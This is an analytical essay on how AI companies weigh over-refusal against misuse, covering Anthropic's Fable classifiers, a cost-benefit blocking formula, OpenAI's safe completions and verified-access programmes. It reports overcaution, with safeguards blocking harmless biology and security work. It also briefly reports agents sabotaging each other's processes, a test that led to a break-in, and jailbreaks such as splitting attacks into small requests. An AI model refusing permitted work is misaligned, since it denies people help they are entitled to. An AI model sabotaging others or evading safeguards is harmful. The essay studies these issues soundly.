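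Other cases from 2026 make Campos's theory harder to believe. Campos points out that many incidents involve cybersecurity and cyber testing. But in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reduced the models' trained refusals and left out the usual classifiers, according to onyxdigital's blog post *When the defenders got locked out*. Serious misbehaviour therefore occurred where the theory would predict less of it. This does not refute the theory, because models with reduced refusals may keep other effects of earlier training. A simpler explanation for why so many incidents involve cybersecurity is that testers in this field give agents hacking tools and tell them to break into things.

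Agents can also misbehave when a task involves no forbidden subject. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents the same computer. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Within four hours of noticing one another, they decided that their rivals were sabotaging them and began killing each other's processes. Conflicting goals were enough to produce something that looks like paranoia. A safety block also stands between an agent and its task, and the agent might misbehave for that reason alone.

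Campos proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. Researchers would write tasks ranging from close to cybersecurity to plainly unrelated to it, and measure how often a model acts against its user at each distance. Campos predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. Outside researchers could run this test, but a rise would not be enough to show that safety tuning is the cause, since the tasks near cybersecurity might also be harder or more adversarial.

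A second experiment would address that problem by comparing models with weak and strong safety tuning, each with filters ranging from none to very strict. If misbehaviour near cybersecurity increased with the tuning while the tasks stayed the same, Campos would have good evidence. If it increased only with the filters, blocked goals would be the likelier cause. Developers would probably have to run most of this experiment, because they control the versions with reduced safeguards.

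## The trade-off between lost help and prevented harm

Better training examples and filters with more context reduce the number of mistakes, but a company still has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 knowing that its safeguards would block many harmless requests. The argument for doing this on purpose has four premises:

1. The worst harms that a model could contribute to are very large.
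2. The model gives wrongdoers real uplift.
3. Blocking a request denies them that uplift.
4. Honest users lose less than the blocking prevents.

If all four premises hold for a type of request, a company should block it even when nearly everyone who sends it is honest. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the strength of that objection depends on the field.

### How large is the harm?

Anthropic relies on this premise most in biology, where it says misuse of Fable 5 "could potentially be catastrophic". A pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims. Most cyberattacks do more limited damage, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can also kill people.

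If the severity of a possible harm were enough to justify blocking an answer, the company should also block school biology and most of chemistry, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a large enough harm would outweigh an honest user's loss. Defenders of blocking can reply that the decision should also depend on how much a particular answer raises the chance of a catastrophe, and an explanation of cell division raises it by practically nothing.

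Companies try to estimate what their models could contribute. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. In cybersecurity, it put the model in the lower of two risk tiers, where large operations still depend on people.

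These estimates support blocking practical help with dangerous pathogens, but not blocking all of biology, which Fable 5's first classifier came close to doing. In a small test at launch, seconds0 found that the classifier blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology.

### How much does the model add?

Some of the evidence for uplift in biology comes from tests on a type of virus used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. Anthropic tested whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Mythos 5's class did better than specialised protein models, without special training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and making a working weapon would take much more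 than a good prediction.

In security, how much a more capable model helps attackers depends on the task. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an earlier version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for the less capable Opus 5. In another test, the models had to find flaws for themselves, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%. By these results, barring Mythos 5.1 from building attacks withheld a good deal of help from attackers, but barring it from finding flaws withheld little that they couldn't get from Opus 5.

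Open-weight models are the main problem for this premise. They trail the leading models by only some months, the ones tested in *CyberDualEval* refused almost no requests, and nobody can recall a model after its release.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable, because software makers can use the stronger model first and fix the bugs it finds. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who says each round of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Each new model can also help users find bugs they couldn't find before. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The head start is worth less in biology, where developing a vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer than a few months.

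This reply supports a block only until the same help becomes freely available. A company that relies on it should therefore keep comparing its model with the best open-weight models and lift the blocks that no longer keep anything from attackers.

### Does blocking stop wrongdoers?

Anthropic reports that Fable 5, with its safeguards in place, complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks in an outside partner's test, even when the testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough for it to notice them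 in time.

Safeguards are therefore likely to work best against people with little skill, including those with only basic training whom Anthropic worries Mythos 5.1 could help. They are likely to work less well against the well-resourced groups Anthropic also worries about, such as state weapons programmes, because these groups can afford to search for jailbreaks or run powerful models of their own.

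Bianco's objection, that blocking slows defenders but not attackers, also applies here. An attacker can switch to a somewhat worse open-weight model, but the hospital administrator may be unable to switch at all. Exemptions for defenders only partly solve this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes reduced safeguards for organisations that join its Cyber Verification Program, but this helps only those that Anthropic has accepted before they need it. An administrator who discovers an attack on Saturday night can't wait for an application to be approved. If a block delays her, the resulting damage is the same kind of harm the block was supposed to prevent, and it has to be counted against the block.

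### What do honest users lose?

Fable passes most flagged requests to an Opus model, so an honest user usually still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality. For many questions that difference is small. Either model would probably explain a blood test in much the same way, for example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the other version of the model, scored 75.3%.

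Anthropic also compares blocking with a delayed release, which would have kept programmers, lawyers and everyone else waiting for a more precise biology classifier. Compared with waiting, broad blocking leaves biologists no worse off in the meantime, and everyone else gets the model sooner. The comparison no longer supports broad blocking once that classifier is ready.

The losses are much larger for researchers. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A safeguard that blocks work on toxins could delay the next such drug, and people would also die because of that delay. This premise is therefore easy to accept in the case of a patient reading a blood test but doubtful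 in the case of a drug developer.

### A rule for deciding when to block

A simple formula combines the four premises. It has the same form as the one for training penalties, but it counts effects on people instead of points in a scoring scheme. For a group of requests that a classifier cannot tell apart, *p* is again the share that comes from wrongdoers. B is the benefit an honest user loses when the company blocks a request, and H is the harm it prevents when it blocks a wrongdoer. Blocking does more good than harm when

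***p* > B / (B + H)**

H, the prevented harm, depends on how much damage a successful attack would do, how much the answer raises the chance of success, and how likely the block is to keep the answer from the attacker.

Suppose a virology question could contribute to an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The answer raises a wrongdoer's chance of success by one in 8,000, and the block works 80% of the time. H, the expected harm prevented by refusing a wrongdoer, is then $10 billion × 1/8,000 × 0.8, or $1 million. An honest user who gets no answer loses an hour of work, worth $50. Blocking is the better choice if more than about one asker in 20,000 is a wrongdoer.

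If the true share is one in 10,000, the company should block the requests, because every 10,000 blocked requests cost honest users about $500,000 but reduce the expected harm by $1 million. All these figures are invented, as are those in the table. The table shows what happens when the same help is available elsewhere.

| Situation | B | H | Block if wrongdoers exceed | Better choice at 1 in 10,000 |
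|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else offers the help | $50 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Block |
| Wrongdoers can get 90% of it elsewhere | $50 | $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Answer |
| Wrongdoers and honest users can both get 90% of it elsewhere | $5 | $100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Block |
| Textbooks already contain everything a wrongdoer needs, and the model only saves time | $50 | $100 | 1 in 3 | Answer |

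When an open-weight model gives wrongdoers 90% of the same help, H shrinks by 90%, and the loss from blocking is now five times the harm it prevents. But honest users may also be able to use that model. If their loss also shrinks by 90%, the threshold returns to where it started. The availability of other models therefore strengthens the case for answering only if wrongdoers can use them more easily than honest users can. This is plausible in security, where attackers have a strong motive to switch and a hospital may lack the means, but a critic has to show it for each field.

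Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing reduces the lost help, because the honest user still gets an answer. It also prevents less harm, to the extent that the weaker model helps the wrongdoer.

The formula is exact, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of virology questions that come from would-be poisoners, or for how much one answer helps them. In the example, cutting H by just over half reverses the decision, and sensible people could disagree about H by a factor of a hundred. The formula can still show where they disagree. Bianco and Anthropic, for instance, differ mainly about whether blocking stops attackers and how much it hinders defenders.

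A company's own interests may also distort its estimates. It faces lawsuits, regulation and public anger if its model contributes to a disaster, but nobody may ever know if the model fails to help with a new drug. The company will therefore tend to give B too little weight, although customers can counteract this by leaving when the model refuses their requests.

### Why Anthropic adds a safety margin

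The rule assumes that a company knows *p*, but a classifier only estimates it. If the company blocked only requests with an estimated risk above the threshold, some harmful ones would get through because their estimates were too low. Where H is far larger than B, it makes sense to lower the threshold to catch more of them. The safety margin is the band of requests between the lowered threshold and the one the company would use if its classifier made no errors.

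Anthropic says the margin includes many harmless uses that it "would prefer to allow", so blocking them is over-refusal even by the company's standards.

The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, a person who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only tasks that were probably harmless. Anthropic includes the technique that Amazon's researchers reported in June among these jailbreaks, because it unlocked routine defensive work.

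A margin can be too wide even if it prevents more harm than it costs overall, because the rule has to hold at the boundary as well as on average. Suppose the inner half of a margin contains 100,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. At the invented values above, blocking them costs about $5 million and prevents $50 million of harm. The outer half also contains 100,000 requests, but only one is harmful, so blocking them costs about $5 million and prevents $1 million of harm. Blocking the whole margin costs about $10 million and prevents $51 million of harm, but the company would do better to stop blocking the outer half.

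### Four categories of security use

For Fable 5's security classifiers, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories and described what it wanted to happen to each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
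| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The categories follow the same logic as the formula. Prohibited uses have a large H and usually a small B. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for hiding from security software, but blocks them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks. Benign uses have a large B and almost no H. A task's category can also change. Finding a certain kind of flaw moves from high-risk to low-risk once other widely available models can do this, because Fable then adds little to what an attacker already has.

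Incident response and malware reverse engineering are both on the benign list, but Fable may still block them. Anthropic says the classifiers are not meant to stop benign uses and that any such blocks are probably false positives caused by the safety margin. The hospital administrator may therefore get a weaker model while doing work that Anthropic explicitly wants to support. Log analysis is also on the list, yet the safeguards stopped most of Fable's attempts at it in the Cisco Talos test.

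Some of these errors are hard to avoid because some benign requests closely resemble prohibited ones. Analyzing malware to see how it works is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but both involve reading the program line by line and explaining why it behaves as it does. An investigator who asks why ransomware crashed on one server but not another is analyzing it, but her question sounds like a request for debugging help.

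### Fable's classifiers from June to November 2026

Fable's first six months show how much a company can narrow such a margin after launch, but they are weaker evidence of how much doing so reduced safety.

| Date | Reported change | What Anthropic counted | Evidence about missed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Sessions of all users | No compliance in a partner's test of single requests |
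| 1 July | More false positives in routine coding, with no rate | Not stated | New classifier blocks one known bypass over 99% of the time |
| August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks in tests across its products | Classifier "generally" still catches harmful research, with no rate |
| September | About 60% fewer security interventions | Interventions per Claude Code session | Practically all harmful test examples flagged |
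| November | About 55% fewer blocks | Blocks in early tests of three products | An assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement on 9 June that "most" biology and chemistry requests would trigger a fallback. In August the company said the same safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. It had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters quite sensitive and possibly frustrating, but described Anthropic as "intellectually consistent" in using them.

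Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

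The order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic says it then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, H for that answer was close to zero, while the suspension took all of Fable's help away from every user. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. It adds that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the update and found both versions extremely strong.

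The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes additional limitations on the model. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Judged request by request, this was a poor trade-off, because much weaker models could provide the answers it withheld. But if the classifier helped persuade the government to lift the controls, it gave users access to everything else Fable could do, which was worth far more to them than avoiding the extra interruptions.

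Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that blocked biology requests had become a running joke by August. Users had also complained that harmless requests stopped sessions in the middle of a task. Anthropic's update let through many more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it was a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented it as a fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could leave quite different numbers of fallbacks. If, for example, 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch involved harmless elementary questions and 100 involved research, an 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 150, while an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 235.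 Neither description gives the share of biology requests that still trigger a fallback.

**Security.** The 60% reduction with Fable 5.1 has the same problem. Anthropic describes it once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in interventions per session, which also include correct blocks. Part of the fall came from a policy change that let the model look for flaws in source code. If, for example, 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had blocked such searches, allowing them would account for half of the reduction without making the classifier more accurate.

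The size of the reported improvement also depends on the baseline. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may include the classifier that had increased false positives in July. If so, some of the improvement only reversed that increase. The system card instead compares false positives with those at Fable 5's launch. It also mentions a wider safety margin, which seems to contradict the fall in false positives, but the margin is probably being compared with that of Opus 5, whose safeguards still trigger less often.

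Pogorelec reports that with Fable 5.2, in November, blocks fell by about 60% in security and 40% in biology compared with Fable 5.1. If those were the only two kinds of block, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned security. The 60% cut in September followed by another 60% in November would leave 16% of the original security interventions. This is only a rough estimate, because the September figure covers sessions in Claude Code, while the November figure covers blocks in three products.

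### Whether fewer blocks meant more misses

A company can reduce blocks by improving its classifier or by accepting more risk, and readers can't tell which it did from the total alone. Suppose a classifier blocks 10,000 harmless requests and 95 of 100 harmful ones. A better classifier might block only 4,500 harmless requests and still block 95 harmful ones. Raising the old classifier's threshold might also reduce the harmless blocks to 4,500, but block only 80 harmful requests. Total blocks fall by about 55% in both cases.

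In the best published evidence on this point, Anthropic measured the share of harmful security examples that each model's safeguards flagged, and Fable 5.1's reached the top of the scale. This makes a large loss of protection unlikely, at least against requests like those in the test. But the test can't show a small difference between two systems that both reach the top. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 examples.

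Anthropic also tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model and go back to try a different approach after each block. It has commissioned tests from outside organisations and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These tests address deliberate evasion, which a count of flagged examples does not measure, but they concern security. In its announcement of the August change in biology, where it fears the greatest harm, Anthropic offers only the word "generally" as assurance.

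In the invented example, raising the threshold spares 5,500 honest users a needless block and lets 15 more harmful requests through. The change is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through does less than about 367 times as much harm as a needless block. That may well be true for a question about a common software flaw. With the figures used earlier for virology, each miss does 20,000 times as much harm as a needless block, so even 15 more would outweigh the benefit.

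## Ways to withhold less without giving more help to attackers

A company can reduce false positives by retraining its classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable in biology. Three other approaches change what the decision to refuse depends on: the answer the model would give, the technical content of the request, or the identity of the person asking.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its model o3 to decide from the request whether to help fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily that goes wrong. They asked o3 twice for the same specifications of an electrical circuit that ignites firework material from a distance. The model supplied all the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when they asked more bluntly how to light the material, although the figures would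 have been equally useful to a bomb maker both times.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is the safe completion. The model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

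***r* = *h* × *s***

A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give general guidance.

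The same formula can train a model to withhold too much. If a request is harmless but the safety grader scores the full answer at 0.5 because of its subject, that answer gets a reward of 0.5, while the vaguer one still gets 0.6. Training then rewards the model for leaving out details it should have given, and a count of refusals would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, models were to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, as well as requests that came close to that. Under the new one, a reply is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier to carry out. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse even general information if a user says outright that he wants to hurt someone.

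### How safe completions compare with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair were both similar to OpenAI's small o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. A grading model judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

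The small model with safe-completion training was safer than its refusal-trained counterpart on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the small models, safe-completion training also raised helpfulness for every kind of prompt, but only modestly for harmless and dual-use ones. The gain exceeded a full point only for malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 on the scale and a reply with safety advice scores 2, so better refusals probably account for much of the improvement. Some of it may have reached honest users, because the system that sorted the prompts tended to label arguably dual-use ones as malicious.

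Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over answers that the grader considered safe, so their scores also leave out the loss when a model stops giving unsafe answers that honest users would have found very helpful. In the fireworks example, o3 gave a legitimate technician everything she needed. GPT-5 withheld the figures and referred her to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. That may well be the right decision, but the model with safe-completion training withheld more here than the one with refusal training.

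Human reviewers preferred the new method too. In 2,000 comparisons of the small models, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. OpenAI had chosen reviewers with a good record in office-type knowledge work, who may not notice when an answer lacks a detail that a specialist needs.

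The most convincing result is that, on 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the small models, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on these prompts by about half a point without reducing safety. That gain is an average over all the prompts, only some of which were harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so it doesn't show how much biologists with harmless questions benefited.

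OpenAI continued to use the method in GPT-5.3-Codex, for high-risk dual-use requests about security, and was still using it in GPT-5.5 in May 2026. An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, let models override instructions in categories "that require refusal or safe completion", according to a copy on the developer site CSDN.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that models should stay within fixed safety limits and weigh the likely results of what they do. Both ideas fit safe completions, which limit what an answer may contain and judge it by what it could lead to. But intent still matters, because under the new Spec models should also use conversations and memories to work out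 what people intend.

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, the examples will help least with dual-use requests, where the answer is seldom obvious.

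### When a partial answer is enough

A partial answer is useful if the user can finish her task with it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a good test case, in which a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Defenders need such demonstrations to check whether a repair has worked. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 may get a notice that the system has flagged the chat. If the model safe-completes instead, it declines to write the attack but offers rules for finding attacks in logs and a program that checks which version of the software is installed.

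The version check can confirm that an administrator has installed the update, but not that the update protects her unusual setup. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says that confirming a flaw is dangerous is almost impossible without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may matter only in a rare configuration. His argument appears in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits the site noworries.news and does not say where Anley made the remark.

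In medicine, the missing detail can be the entire answer. If a pharmacist needs a reduced dose and gets an accurate page about kidney function that leaves it out, a grader who doesn't have to fill the prescription may still give the page a good score.

A partial answer should at least make clear what it leaves out. GPT-5's reply about fireworks does this well. It lists the figures it omits, identifies the documents that contain them and includes a calculation template without numbers. A licensed technician with the manufacturer's data sheet could probably fill in the rest. If the reply had given incomplete figures without disclosing the gaps, she might have relied on them.

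The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more explanatory and constructive but, by design, does not change which requests the model refuses. It could save a blocked user some time, though it does not reduce the number of people who are blocked.

### Irregular's five criteria

Safe-completion training still needs a policy on which details are too dangerous. In February 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, proposed a way to write one for cybersecurity. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, experts rate a request by five criteria and ignore the user's stated purpose.

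The paper applies the criteria to two nearly identical requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Both concern persistence, as did the hospital administrator's question. The two requests are equivalent under three standard classifications of attacks, but Irregular's experts rated them differently on three of the five criteria.

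| Criterion | What the experts judge | Windows computer | Cisco device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm an attacker could do with it | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Apprentice (about 1–3 years) | Expert (10 years or more) |
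| Defensive benefit | How much the answer improves the user's security | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Many ordinary Windows programs start automatically, administrators routinely set this up, and antivirus software would probably detect abuse. Fewer people have an innocent reason to do this on the Cisco device, where detection is weaker and the work takes more skill. A company could therefore answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one, whereas a ban on the whole topic would block both.

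The decision to answer a request depends on the policy applied to the request's ratings. The strictest of the paper's sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse both requests, because the experts rated the defensive benefit of each as negligible. That rating is odd for the Windows request, which the paper describes as having "meaningful defensive relevance". The administrator needs this kind of knowledge to remove the malware from her server, but the strict policy would refuse her question too if the experts rated it the same way.

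The argument for ignoring stated intent relies largely on another pair of requests. In both, the user asks the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that may contain passwords, copy them and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused when the user first stated a malicious purpose, but complied when the user left it out. Irregular's experts judged that the action would do a meaningful part of an attacker's work and that honest users would rarely need it. The models were therefore too helpful when they complied, and judging these requests by content would mean refusing more.

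Ignoring an admission of bad intent is harder to defend than ignoring a claim of good intent, because people with harmless aims rarely say they want to rob someone. OpenAI's policy for safe completions treats a clear wish to do harm as a reason to refuse, which is better than ignoring it.

Nobody has yet shown that the framework reduces over-refusal. The paper offers worked examples but reports no test of a model or classifier trained on the ratings. Experts had to produce the ratings by hand, and they did not always agree. Irregular's own summary, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, calls the framework a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. The frequency ratings are especially subjective because specialists base them on the places where they have worked.

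The criteria also leave out how often attackers make a request. The rule for deciding when to block depends on the share of askers who are attackers, which can't be calculated from the frequency of honest use alone. The paper suggests adding the frequency of illegitimate use in future, which would improve the criteria if anyone could estimate it.

An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each get a harmless rating. The paper cites GTG-1002, a largely AI-run spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example. Detecting this requires a record of what each user has asked over time. The paper also suggests looser policies for users who have verified their identity, which the large companies now offer.

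### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Checking users' identities can justify answering a question that the same model should otherwise block. In the invented virology example, blocking was the better choice if more than one asker in 20,000 was a wrongdoer. If the share is one in 10,000 among the public but one in 100,000 among verified users, the company should block the question for the public and answer it for verified users.

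| Programme or level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted individuals and organisations | Finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview, May 2026) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, after stronger checks | Authorised penetration testing and controlled attacks |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
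| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions | More detailed answers on dual-use biology |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research |

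OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. That April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced new access levels and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI initially limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and also gave it to government testers in the United States and Britain.

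GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI expected it to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. The company demonstrated the difference by asking both models to try an attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with verified access offered to help the user check her own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test server.

Anthropic changes the safeguards around its existing models instead. Until October, its Cyber Verification Program had a single level for certain Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it now has three levels, which also cover Mythos. Even the highest level bars extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

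At its ordinary verified level, OpenAI still blocks credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Even after verification, it is unclear whether the hospital administrator would get an answer, because her question involves both malware analysis, which OpenAI unlocks, and persistence, which it blocks. Anthropic's Defense Access seems a better fit, since it explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis.

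The biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It still blocks answers associated with weapons. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In September the program had enrolled only its first participants, but by November biomedical organisations could apply. Approval for cybersecurity does not cover biology, so a laboratory that also wants help with attacks on its computers needs two approvals.

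Neither company has published how often verified users are refused compared with ordinary users, which is the obvious way to test these programmes. In the Cisco Talos log test, Fable's safeguards blocked most attempts from a verified account. That result may not count against verification, because Anthropic's programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models that August, and approval may not have loosened Fable's safeguards at all.

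### Complaints about verified access

The engineer who wrote on ./techtipsy about his blocked one-line repair raises most of the common complaints about applying for approval: he would have to wait, provide identity documents and lose any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic might still turn him down. Anthropic means to allow repairs like his without approval, so applying only makes the user do the work of correcting the company's mistake.

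Anthropic has shortened the wait for defenders. In October it aimed to decide within seven business days, and its target for Defense Access is now two days, though even that is too long for a team already under attack. Red Team Access has a two-week target, but high demand has slowed reviews. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval.

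Anthropic says that Persona, an identity-verification company, collects and holds the identity document and selfie, and that neither is stored on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them, and contracts restrict what its partners may do with the data. This addresses the worry that Anthropic will use the documents for something else. It does less to address the engineer's fear of a leak, because Persona still holds a copy.

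The conflict over data retention is harder to resolve, because the companies want records so that they can detect attacks split into small requests, but a security team's requests can contain secrets. InternetUA reports that Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability company Crowdfense, searches for flaws and builds exploits only on local systems so that the material never leaves them. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a patch exists.

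Anthropic has gradually relaxed this requirement. In April, an early application form, the *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to keep. By July, Anthropic said such an organisation could join through a separate workspace with retention switched on. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep that exemption inside the programme, so the engineer's complaint no longer applies to them. For other customers, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

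Anthropic is also introducing a system in which large customers store the records in their own cloud and, by default, do any human review themselves. That would resolve most of the conflict for a bank, but an independent researcher is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI likewise warns that it may limit use of its more permissive models when data isn't retained, particularly on other companies' platforms.

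Approved users can still be refused. InternetUA reports complaints that verified users can get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal to the same request on different days. The article gives no rates, but the complaint is plausible because models' answers vary from run to run. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

Some of these blocks come from account problems. In an approval e-mail from September, Anthropic (2026) tells customers to check that they are signed in to the organisation it approved, because approval does not carry over to a personal workspace or a new account. In many products, administrators must also switch the access on. If a company exceeds its seat limit for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. A defender may therefore have trouble telling whether a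 refusal is a false positive or the result of an account problem.

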